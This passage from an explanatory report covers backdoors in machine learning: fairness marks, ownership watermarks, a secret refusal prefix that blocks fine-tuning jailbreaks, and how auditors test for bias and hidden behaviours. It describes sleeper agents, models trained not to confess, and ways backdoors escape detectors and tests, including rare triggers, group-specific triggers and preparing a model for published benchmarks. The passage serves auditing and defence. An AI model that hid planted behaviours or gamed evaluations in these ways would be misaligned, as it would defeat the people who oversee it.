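Without marks, 25% of the men and 67% of the women have the label. The share is 40% both among men with a blue mark and among women with a red one. A teacher that accurately accounts for gender and mark color therefore starts from the same estimate for everyone in step 4, and its predictions can differ only because of the rest of the picture.

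### How well the counter-bias works

On test photographs with the opposing marks, the equalized odds gap between men and women fell from 25.83 to 2.79, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between age groups fell from 20.18 to 4.69. Accuracy, averaged equally over both groups and both labels, rose from 75.9% to 78.0% when the groups were split by sex and stayed at about 78% when they were split by age.

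Those results are for the teacher. For the student, which sees no marks, Wu and colleagues give exactly the same gaps and accuracies. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on every figure, so the same measurements probably appear twice, and it is unclear which model produced them. The other tests of the finished method are better evidence that the student works:

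| Prediction | Trait | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, student | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | Sex | 16.1 | 1.6 | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Wavy hair | Sex | 30.4 | 5.2 | 70.4% | 73.9% |
| Grey hair | Age | 24.4 | 12.5 | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Wavy hair | Age | 5.3 | 0.6 | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Over 35 years old | Race | 11.5 | 0.8 | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| High use of medical care | Race | 12.5 | 1.8 | 68.7% | 73.1% |
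| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 4.9 | 3.4 | 75.2% | 79.2% |

The last two rows come from survey and census records, where the mark was an extra column. The gap narrowed in every test, though by very different amounts, and accuracy fell in two. Across the six CelebA tasks, the gap averaged 4.55, compared with 6.71 for the best of five rival methods.

Users of the teacher model need to know each person's sex or age to choose the right mark, and they would need the same information to apply group-specific cut-offs. The student model takes ordinary photographs, so it can be used without that information.

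Anyone who can add a mark to a photograph can shift the teacher's answer, but the student mostly lacks this trigger. Wu and colleagues conclude that the student does not rely on the marks, though their results show some remaining effect. In the attractiveness task, putting red marks on all the photographs lowered the student's accuracy from 78.3% to 74.6%, while an ordinary classifier's accuracy hardly changed. For men alone, the student's accuracy was 79.8% with blue marks and 73.4% with red ones.

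The developer still needs to know the sex or age of everyone in the training data. The method handles only one trait at a time, because the marks quickly lose their effect as the number of different marks grows. It also relies on the labels being correct. If the people who labelled the photographs judged men more harshly, the student will reproduce their judgements about equally well for men and women, so the gap between the two groups can be small even though the judgements are unfair.

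### Two related methods

Wu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Backdoor Attack*, had earlier marked data instead of deleting it. A standard way to balance the photographs in the example would be to delete 400 of the 600 men without the label and 400 of the 800 women with it. Each sex would then have equal numbers with and without the label. The 2022 method keeps those 800 photographs but marks them, using a different mark for each sex. Because the mark reveals the label, the model learns these examples quickly, and they have little influence on how it classifies unmarked photographs.

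With sex as the trait, the average gap over 34 tasks fell from 15.2 to 5.6, compared with 7.0 when the researchers deleted the surplus. Overall accuracy fell from 87.2% to 82.1%, a smaller loss than deletion caused. The finished model works on unmarked images, but a mark would still trigger the label that the model learned to associate with it. To prevent this, the researchers tried putting the marks in a fourth image channel, alongside red, green and blue. The developer can then set that channel to zero for every user's image, or remove the weights that process it. Neither fix changed the accuracy averaged over groups and labels.

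Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, made an existing classifier fairer without changing the model. They searched for a single pattern that software adds to every input, for example as a border around each image. According to their theory, the pattern signals one group so strongly that the classifier treats everyone as a member of it. When the classifier predicted hair colour, its bias scores on two fairness measures were 10.5% and 36.5% lower than those of a retraining method with similar accuracy. Users do not need to know anyone's group, but the pattern works only if the classifier has never trained with it. Otherwise the classifier could learn to ignore it, since it is the same on every input.

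### Backdoors as ownership marks

A company that suspects a competitor of running a stolen copy of its model can usually only send inputs to the competitor's model and see the outputs. It can still test for copying if it gave its own model a trigger-based watermark, by training the model before release to give chosen answers to a secret set of unusual inputs. The company sends those inputs to the suspect model and counts the matches. If an unrelated model had a 10% chance of matching each answer independently, the chance of at least eight matches in ten would be about one in 2.7 million.

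Each ownership check shows some of the secret inputs to the suspected thief, who can learn to recognise and block them. *BlindSpot*, by Lounici, Önen and colleagues, cites earlier work in which a thief could detect such inputs with 99% accuracy, though with a 7% loss on normal data. A thief may also try to erase the watermark by training the model further. Because the watermark is itself a backdoor, better tools for removing malicious backdoors also help thieves remove watermarks.

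Researchers often call the equivalent marks in language models fingerprints. *CTCC* (2025) lists several ways to attack them, including fine-tuning the stolen model, merging it with another and filtering its inputs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that most durability tests have covered only ordinary changes, such as simple further training or a new system prompt. *iSeal* (2025) reports that under stronger attacks, in which the thief controls the software around the model, the success rate of earlier methods fell to 0%, while its own method still identified the model every time.

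### Proving ownership by treating a subgroup differently

BlindSpot replaces the secret inputs with a secret bias. The owner writes a private rule that sorts the training data into subgroups, such as by image brightness. The owner then chooses several subgroups with no strong existing bias and pushes each towards a randomly chosen answer by changing labels or adding misleading examples. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it ordinary inputs, sorts the answers by the private rule and looks for the planted differences. The inputs reveal nothing about the planted bias, so the owner can repeat the check as often as necessary.

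Lounici and colleagues tested the method on German credit records and on images of blood cells that might contain malaria parasites. In the altered subgroups, the watermarked models gave the planted answers at least 99% of the time, while models without the watermark did so about half the time. Accuracy elsewhere fell by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points.

They also compared BlindSpot with the trigger-based watermark that Adi and colleagues proposed in 2018, using two collections of everyday images. The trigger-based watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy, while BlindSpot reduced it by about two points. When a thief trained a copy on the stolen model's answers, using half of the original data, the match with the planted answers fell from 98–100% to about 52%. A 52% match might not meet a strict threshold, but an unrelated model matched only 10%.

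The figures for lost accuracy don't show the harm to people in the altered subgroups, who bear most of it. Suppose a lender's secret subgroup contains 1,000 of its 100,000 applicants, 600 of whom would repay, and the planted answer is "refuse". If the model would normally approve 90% of applicants who would repay, about 540 of them lose a loan so that the lender can recognise its model. In the malaria task, pushing a subgroup towards "uninfected" would make the model miss infections.

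The subgroup does not have to match any race, sex or age group, so a normal fairness audit could easily miss it. The owner also has a reason to hide it from the people affected, since anyone who knows the rule can find the watermark. A trigger-based watermark avoids this problem because its wrong answers occur on inputs the owner made up, not on real people's cases.

Lounici and colleagues do not discuss these ethical problems. They suggest using BlindSpot in trial versions, research models and "honeypots", models that a company releases expecting someone to steal them. That would keep the bias out of the owner's main product, but a thief who deployed a honeypot would pass its errors on to real customers.

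### Finding out who is missing from pooled data

Hospitals and research institutes often pool genetic data on a cloud service, where a contributor may not know the make-up of the whole collection. *TRAPDOOR* (Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2021) presents a way for a contributor to find out whether men or white patients dominate the data. It works because the make-up of a dataset affects how easily someone can plant a backdoor in a model trained on it. In a model trained to tell men from women, a backdoor needed fewer poisoned examples and worked more often when 90% of the patients were men than when half were.

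A cancer model predicts the type of tumour, not the patient's sex, so the method needs two triggers. The first makes the model output "liver cancer" for male patients and "ovarian cancer" for female patients. The second overrides that output with another type of cancer. The contributor submits increasing numbers of examples with both triggers and records how often the second trigger works. They then compare this curve with reference curves made from their own data, in which they know the proportion of each sex.

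Sarkar and Maniatakos tested this on data from 2,713 patients with 11 types of cancer. They removed patients to create datasets in which men, or white patients, made up 50% to 80% of the total. The method flagged every dataset with a share of 55% or more and none of the even ones. Its estimates of the share were less accurate. For sex, three estimates were exact and the others were wrong by 5 to 10 percentage points, while for race the error reached 15 points. An error of that size could make a 65% share look like an even split, so detection may not be perfect on other datasets.

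The researchers counted any share of 55% or more as bias, whatever the make-up of the wider population, so a representative dataset could fail the test. The contributor also needs enough similar data to make the reference curves, because curves made for one kind of dataset do not work for another. If the service has records of patients' sex and race, counting the patients in each group is much simpler. The method leaves two working triggers in a medical model, so it would be safer to run the check on a separate copy that nobody uses for diagnosis.

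### A secret prefix that protects refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a chatbot on their own examples. A few harmful examples can undo the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor to protect that training. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each pairing a harmful question with a refusal, and starts each one with a secret string of random text. The customer's examples lack this prefix, so the model learns to associate it with refusing. The provider then adds the prefix, hidden from users, to every conversation.

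The researchers fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and measured how often each failed to refuse a harmful question:

| | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After fine-tuning, no protection | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The prefix did more than instruct the model to be careful. A Llama 2 model trained on ordinary safety examples still failed to refuse 33.1% of the questions when the researchers added the prefix. When they left it out for the protected model, the failure rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Scores on general tests were about the same with and without the protection.

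In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a useful task. The protected model failed to refuse 10.6% of harmful questions when the task was summarising conversations and 6.9% when it was writing database queries. The rates were 22.6% and 14.6% with ordinary safety examples.

The protection works only while the provider runs the model and keeps the prefix secret. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the prefix out, and a customer who guesses it could include it in harmful training examples so that it no longer triggers refusals.

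### Whether anyone uses these methods

The published evidence comes from research tests. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe work on beneficial backdoors as "nascent but growing". They gave four language models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, triggers for refusing harmful requests, changing style, controlling access and identifying the model. The planted behaviour appeared in an average of 97% of tests with the trigger and in fewer than 2% without it.

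The triggers were less dependable after changes that a real product might undergo. They mostly survived further training on general instructions, but training on code weakened some of them, and the safety trigger was especially vulnerable in certain models. When the researchers planted all four triggers together in Gemma 2, the access control trigger became much less reliable.

None of these studies reports a commercial product or public service that uses its method. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they added the secret prefix themselves. Of these methods, ownership marks and secret prefixes are the most likely to be in use without being disclosed, because a company that described its mark or prefix in detail would make it easier to defeat.

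## Testing a model from the outside

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so a regulator, customer or journalist can run one without seeing the weights or the training data. The simplest kind compares a model's error rates between groups. Paired tests change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. Automated audits use one language model to question another. All these methods depend heavily on how well the auditor can guess what to look for.

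### Comparing error rates between groups

For this test, the auditor collects cases with known outcomes, sorts them by group and calculates each group's error rates. The UK's National Physical Laboratory did this for the face search that police run on their national database. It measured how often the search returned a match when it should have found nobody. At one of the system's less accurate settings, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. An overall error rate could hide this difference. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later raised the results with the government.

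The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the size of the difference. If both groups have a rate close to p, a difference of d reaches two standard errors when each group contains about

8 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people. For a lender that approves about 90% of good borrowers, a 10-point difference needs 72 good borrowers per group and a 1-point difference needs 7,200. Even a test of that size would miss the difference about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it.

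### Changing only a name, sex or party

Paired tests, such as the hiring tests described earlier, do not require known outcomes. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matched fictitious applications.

The hiring test by Gao and colleagues illustrates the arithmetic. GPT-3.5-turbo had to answer yes or no when asked whether each applicant should advance to a phone interview. The table shows its answers for the 24,024 pairs.

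| Answers to the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the typically White name | 953 |
| Yes only for the typically Black name | 443 |

The 2.12-point gap reported earlier is (953 − 443) / 24,024. Only the 1,396 pairs with different answers contribute to it. If names made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

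(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 185.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a hundredth as many pairs, the two names would have received different answers in about 14 pairs, with perhaps 10 favouring the White name and 4 the Black one. The test value would then be only 1.8, too low to rule out chance.

Testing many models or groups also produces false alarms. For two of the nine later models that favoured Black names, the result is no longer significant after a standard correction for testing 14 models.

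The two inputs must differ only in the detail under test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate salaries, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also contained stereotypically male descriptions, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic".

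The researchers therefore tested the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions, using 300 of the CVs and four models. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

A test may also find no difference because the model did not detect the detail being tested, so an auditor should check for this before calling the model fair. When Keita and colleagues asked four models which ethnic group a CV suggested, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time. For these, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

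An audit's result can also depend on which question the auditor asks. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to advance women, whereas all five models in the salary test estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies used partly different models and applications, but an auditor who tested only advancement or only salary could easily reach the wrong conclusion about hiring as a whole.

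### Paired tests for political bias

Testers can check for political bias by changing the party name attached to a proposal. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They first named no party, then attributed the same motion to each party in turn. Their index for a party is the percentage of motions the model supports with that party's name attached, minus the percentage it supports with no party named. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions without a name and 48 with the party's name, the index is −12.

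Right-wing parties received the most consistent negative scores. The models were small or several years old, so the results provide little evidence about current ones, but the method works on any model. One weakness of the index is that opposite changes cancel out. If a party's name changed ten votes from against to for and ten others from for to against, the index would be 0.

Another approach is to make opposite requests, such as for an essay defending a policy and an essay attacking it. The answers cannot be identical, so someone has to judge whether they are equally good. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, in which another model judged whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5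 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge, which is a conflict of interest. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Anthropic's model 92% of the time, while human judges agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The two models could still share a bias. The test also mainly covered US politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which used the same scoring rules, found that a model's political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, so a test in English may miss a slant in another language.

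Software can now design paired tests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another model's answers, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigation costs about $1 to $2. The same procedure could test whether a party's name causes a hostile answer, but only after the hostile answer has appeared.

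### How many tests a rare bias needs

Suppose a bias affects one ordinary input in 1,000. The chance that a random test misses it is 0.999, and the chance that n independent tests all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the bias at least once, the auditor needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate.

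| Share of inputs that show the bias | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

By the same calculation, if 3,000 random tests reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that the bias affects no more than about one input in 1,000. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 1,000 biased answers daily.

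Researchers trained an Alpaca model to criticise Joe Biden, and it gave negative answers to 44.5% of questions about him. If one question in 1,000 were about Biden, an auditor would need to ask about 6,700 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one negative answer, and might mistake a single one for an ordinary opinion. An auditor who already suspected the topic would need only six questions about him for the same chance.

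A secret phrase is far harder to find. If it has five words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Random tests based on normal conversations may never contain the phrase, however many the auditor runs. This is one reason to use methods that alter the model, such as the limited fine-tuning in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which can bring out a hidden behaviour without the trigger.

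### Agents that question a model

Automated auditing searches for suspicious behavior instead of asking random questions. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and any software involved, while the model under test responds. The auditor can follow up on suspicious answers. A third model then reads the conversation and scores it.

Audit scores depend heavily on the auditor's setup. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri in *Audit tools of the trade* to test whether models cheated on impossible programming tasks, scoring them from 1 to 10. With one combination of auditor and tested model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could also read records of the tested model's earlier behaviour. Most of this effect remained when the auditor received only a short summary of the earlier test. With another combination, giving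 the auditor a real software project for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The tested model stayed the same in each comparison, so a low score may only mean that the auditor created the wrong situations.

Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Petri's judges saw few signs of this in the study, though a model could notice without mentioning it.

### What AuditBench measured

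To find out how often an audit succeeds, researchers need test models, each given a hidden behaviour that the researchers already know. In earlier exercises, teams of people tried to discover the hidden behaviour. Three of four teams succeeded in one exercise, but a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They gave Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several were political or commercial: favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, expressing scepticism about proposed AI regulation, promoting itself, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from one AI company. Others included flattery and inventing citations.

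The researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated a behaviour and others on documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Combining these choices gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each test model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

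| What the investigator had in addition to plain chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The test model continues pieces of raw text; a second model writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The test model writes the user's next message; a second model writes varied prompts | 53.2% |
| The test model continues an answer that someone else began; a second model writes varied prompts | 51.6% |
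| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations conducted by Petri | 30.9% |

The three best tools all use a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When a technique lacked that help, the investigator often ignored it. For example, it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the audits where that was available.

These techniques work because they take the test model out of the assistant role in which it learned to hide the behaviour. For example, plain chat rarely exposed the model that praised one company's researchers. When made to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked for that company. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the two versions with weaker training against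 confession. Members of the public usually cannot use these techniques, because ordinary chat websites do not let them begin the chatbot's answer or remove the chat format.

### Comparison with tools that read internal activity

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator five white-box tools, which read or change the numbers inside the test model as it runs. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, the tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than plain chat.

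One tool, meant to make the test model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. The altered model often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator followed these false leads.

White-box tools helped in some cases. Audits of one model that was sceptical of AI regulation succeeded 1 time in 16 with plain chat, 8 times in 16 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and 14 times in 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Two of the best black-box tools each succeeded 15 times. The researchers had used this model to develop their tools, so it may be an unusually favourable example.

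A later tool also uses access to the weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They reported 59% success with the same kind of investigator, compared with 53% for the next best tool. *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How far the AuditBench results apply

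How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool's overall success rate of 58.0% averages very different results. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. An auditor of a real model would not normally know which group it resembled.

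Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. The investigator was not penalised for nine wrong answers, but a regulator who received ten answers would have to determine which one was right. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

Another difficulty is that the researchers implanted the behaviours with narrow, specialised training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 test models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The behaviour was still much easier to detect with white-box tools after some training methods than after others, and was often hardest to detect when it had been mixed into a model's normal training.

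Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict what caused behaviours that had arisen naturally, although all three had helped in earlier tests with implanted behaviours. The tools might also fail on a bias that a company introduced during normal training, although nobody tested that directly.

The investigator in these audits was Claude Haiku 4.5. Much stronger models now exist, and they might get better results by using the tools more often and interpreting the evidence better. In some failed audits, the investigator already had the evidence. For instance, Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

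Even a better investigator has to find the situation in which the planted behaviour appears. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors who questioned a model from the outside rarely found its secret loyalty (a hidden aim of favouring a particular actor) unless they knew whom it served, but that checks of the training data did find it. Trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need two million conversations.

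### Testing the system people use

Users deal with a complete product, which may include a system prompt, filters and adjustable settings as well as the model. An audit of the model alone would have missed the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa, which was in its system prompt, and ChatGPT's inability to write certain names, which did not occur in OpenAI's interface for developers.

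Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Its comparison included the system prompts for Claude, Grok and Llama but not for GPT-5 or Gemini, so the scores for those two may not describe the chatbots that the public uses. Businesses that build products on Claude do not have to follow Anthropic's standards for political balance, so a good score for Claude does not guarantee that a bank's or newspaper's chatbot running on it is even-handed.

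A system's settings can matter just as much. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police successfully lobbied to use a version of the face search known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. Testing the more accurate version would have revealed little about the searches police were actually running.

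An auditor should test the product with the settings its users get, record the date and version, and repeat the test after every change. If the product shows a bias, testing the model again without the system prompt and filters can help locate the cause.

### When the company knows the questions

Publishing a test lets other people check the results, but it also lets companies prepare their models for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model to be more even-handed, using 3,240 new pairs of prompts based on the categories and task types in Anthropic's political test. A company that only wanted a better score could use the same approach.

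Such a company could train its chatbot to give balanced answers on the 150 topics in the test but leave it slanted on a topic the test doesn't cover. A hiring model could learn to treat the names on a well-known research list equally but still mark down applicants with other names common in the same group. Both models would pass, and their published scores would be accurate for the questions asked.

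An auditor can make it harder to prepare a model for a test by keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly and sending them through ordinary user accounts. The auditor can also compare the model's scores on published and unpublished questions of similar difficulty. If it does much better on the published ones, its good score probably reflects preparation for the test.

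## Examining training data, weights and internal activity

Black-box tests work only if the auditor finds an input that brings out the planted behaviour. Someone with the training data or the model file can look for other traces, such as training examples that don't belong, a trigger encoded in the weights, or unusual activity inside the model as it runs. Developers usually have this access, a regulator may be able to demand it, and anyone can download the weights of an open model.

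### Looking for poisoned training examples

Poisoned examples can leave traces in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the traffic sign attack described earlier, the network could learn to recognise real speed limit signs by their numerals and the mislabelled stop signs by their stickers. The two kinds of image may therefore produce different activations even though they share a label.

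*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for this difference along the direction in which examples with the same label vary most. As *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains, the investigator trains a model on the suspect data and averages the activations for each label. The investigator then measures how far each example is from its label's average along this direction. Suppose 95 normal examples have a value of 0 and 5 poisoned ones have a value of 10. The average is 0.5, so the squared distance is 0.25 for a normal example and 90.25 for a poisoned one. The investigator deletes the most distant examples and trains a new model on the rest.

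The 2018 paper tested the method on small photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten categories. A network trained with 250 poisoned examples misclassified more than 90% of triggered images. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. The retrained network's error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed sorting training examples into groups with similar activations. The investigator then removes or relabels the suspicious group and retrains the model, as the University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes. But software set to make two groups will do so even if no examples are poisoned, so someone has to decide whether the smaller group is poisoned or just unusual.

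Both methods assume that poisoned and normal examples with the same label produce clearly different activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose activations were not clearly different from those of normal images. In each test, 100 of 800 images were poisoned, and the method was set to flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in the best case.

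False alarms could also affect some groups more than others. If group B makes up 5% of a lender's data and its members have different incomes or job histories from everyone else, they may be the examples furthest from the average. Deleting them would leave the model with less information about group B and might make its decisions about that group worse.

A language model can instead read each training example and rate its quality. ChatGPT did this in the Alpaca experiment described earlier and caught most of the slanted answers in most settings. This works only if the problem is visible in a single example. Accurate but uniformly unfavourable articles about a politician could pass, because no single article is faulty. A repaid loan relabelled as a default would also pass, because it looks like any other default, although the bank's payment records would show the error.

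All these checks require the training data. According to TrojAI's documentation, datasets of a billion items are impractical to clean or monitor, and many users receive only a finished model.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detection method that needs only a finished classifier and some clean inputs. For each class, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every input to that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so that class should need a much smaller change than the others.

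For images, the change consists of a pattern p and a mask m. The mask determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

For each class t, the software adjusts m and p to minimise

(average error when the desired output for x′ is t) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

The first term favours changes that work on every image, the second favours small changes, and λ sets the balance between them. The size of the change for that class is the sum of the values in the final mask.

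The software then checks whether any class needs an abnormally small change. It calculates the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose seven classes need changes of 40, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class at 40 has an index of 60 / 14.8, or about 4. The usual limit is 2, so the test flags that class as the likely target of a backdoor.

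A clean model can also exceed the limit. If the sizes follow a bell curve, each class has about a 2.3% chance of looking abnormally small. About one in five clean models with ten classes would then have at least one flagged class, as would about nine in ten with 100 classes.

The test cannot work with only two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", because both sizes are equally far from their median and that distance is the MAD. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the changes is. An auditor of a lending model would need a different comparison, such as with the sizes found in similar models known to be clean.

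### Triggers tied to a group or a topic

Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on every input, but a group-conditional trigger works on only one group. To move everyone to the target class, the reconstructed change would also have to make members of group A look like members of group B. If this increased its size from 40 to 95 in the example, the index would fall from 4 to 0.3. This is a likely reason two reconstruction methods did little better than guessing on the poisoned comment classifiers described earlier. The auditor could run the search on each group separately, but would need to know which group each person belongs to and test the right groups.

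A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the input. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that labels green cars as frogs. Making a car green changes much of the picture, so a search for abnormally small triggers may miss it. The paper's method instead changes the value of each internal neuron, measures the effect on the score for each class, and looks for classes with an unusual pattern of influential neurons. They report that this detected and removed such backdoors in tests on 21 image classifiers.

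A trigger is harder to reconstruct when it is a topic, because many wordings can express the same topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such meaning-based triggers in language models, starting from the known planted behaviour. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes that read internal activity

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. One way to set the weights is to subtract the average activations on ordinary inputs from the average on triggered ones. If the average is (1, 1) on ordinary inputs and (4, 1) on triggered ones, the weights are (3, 0). The two averages then score 3 and 12, and the threshold can be set halfway between them, at 7.5. The probe would flag an input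 with activations (3, 2), which scores 9, but not one with (1.5, 5), which scores 4.5.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The examples used to set up the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

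A probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it could help a company monitor a deployed model but is much less useful to an auditor who does not know the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that it is unrealistic to assume a defender has prompts that activate the backdoor.

Later tests showed that a probe's success depends on how the backdoor was trained. Reese and colleagues tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models from the TrojAI programme. The median AUROC was 0.993, but the average was 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted response had immediately followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had appeared at a random point after the trigger. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers trained the probes on examples containing the trigger and reported the result from the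 best layer for each backdoor.

A successful probe does not show which part of the model causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, it found features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the switch, though removing certain others could suppress it.

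### Microsoft's scanner for open models

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner for Microsoft that needs an open model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

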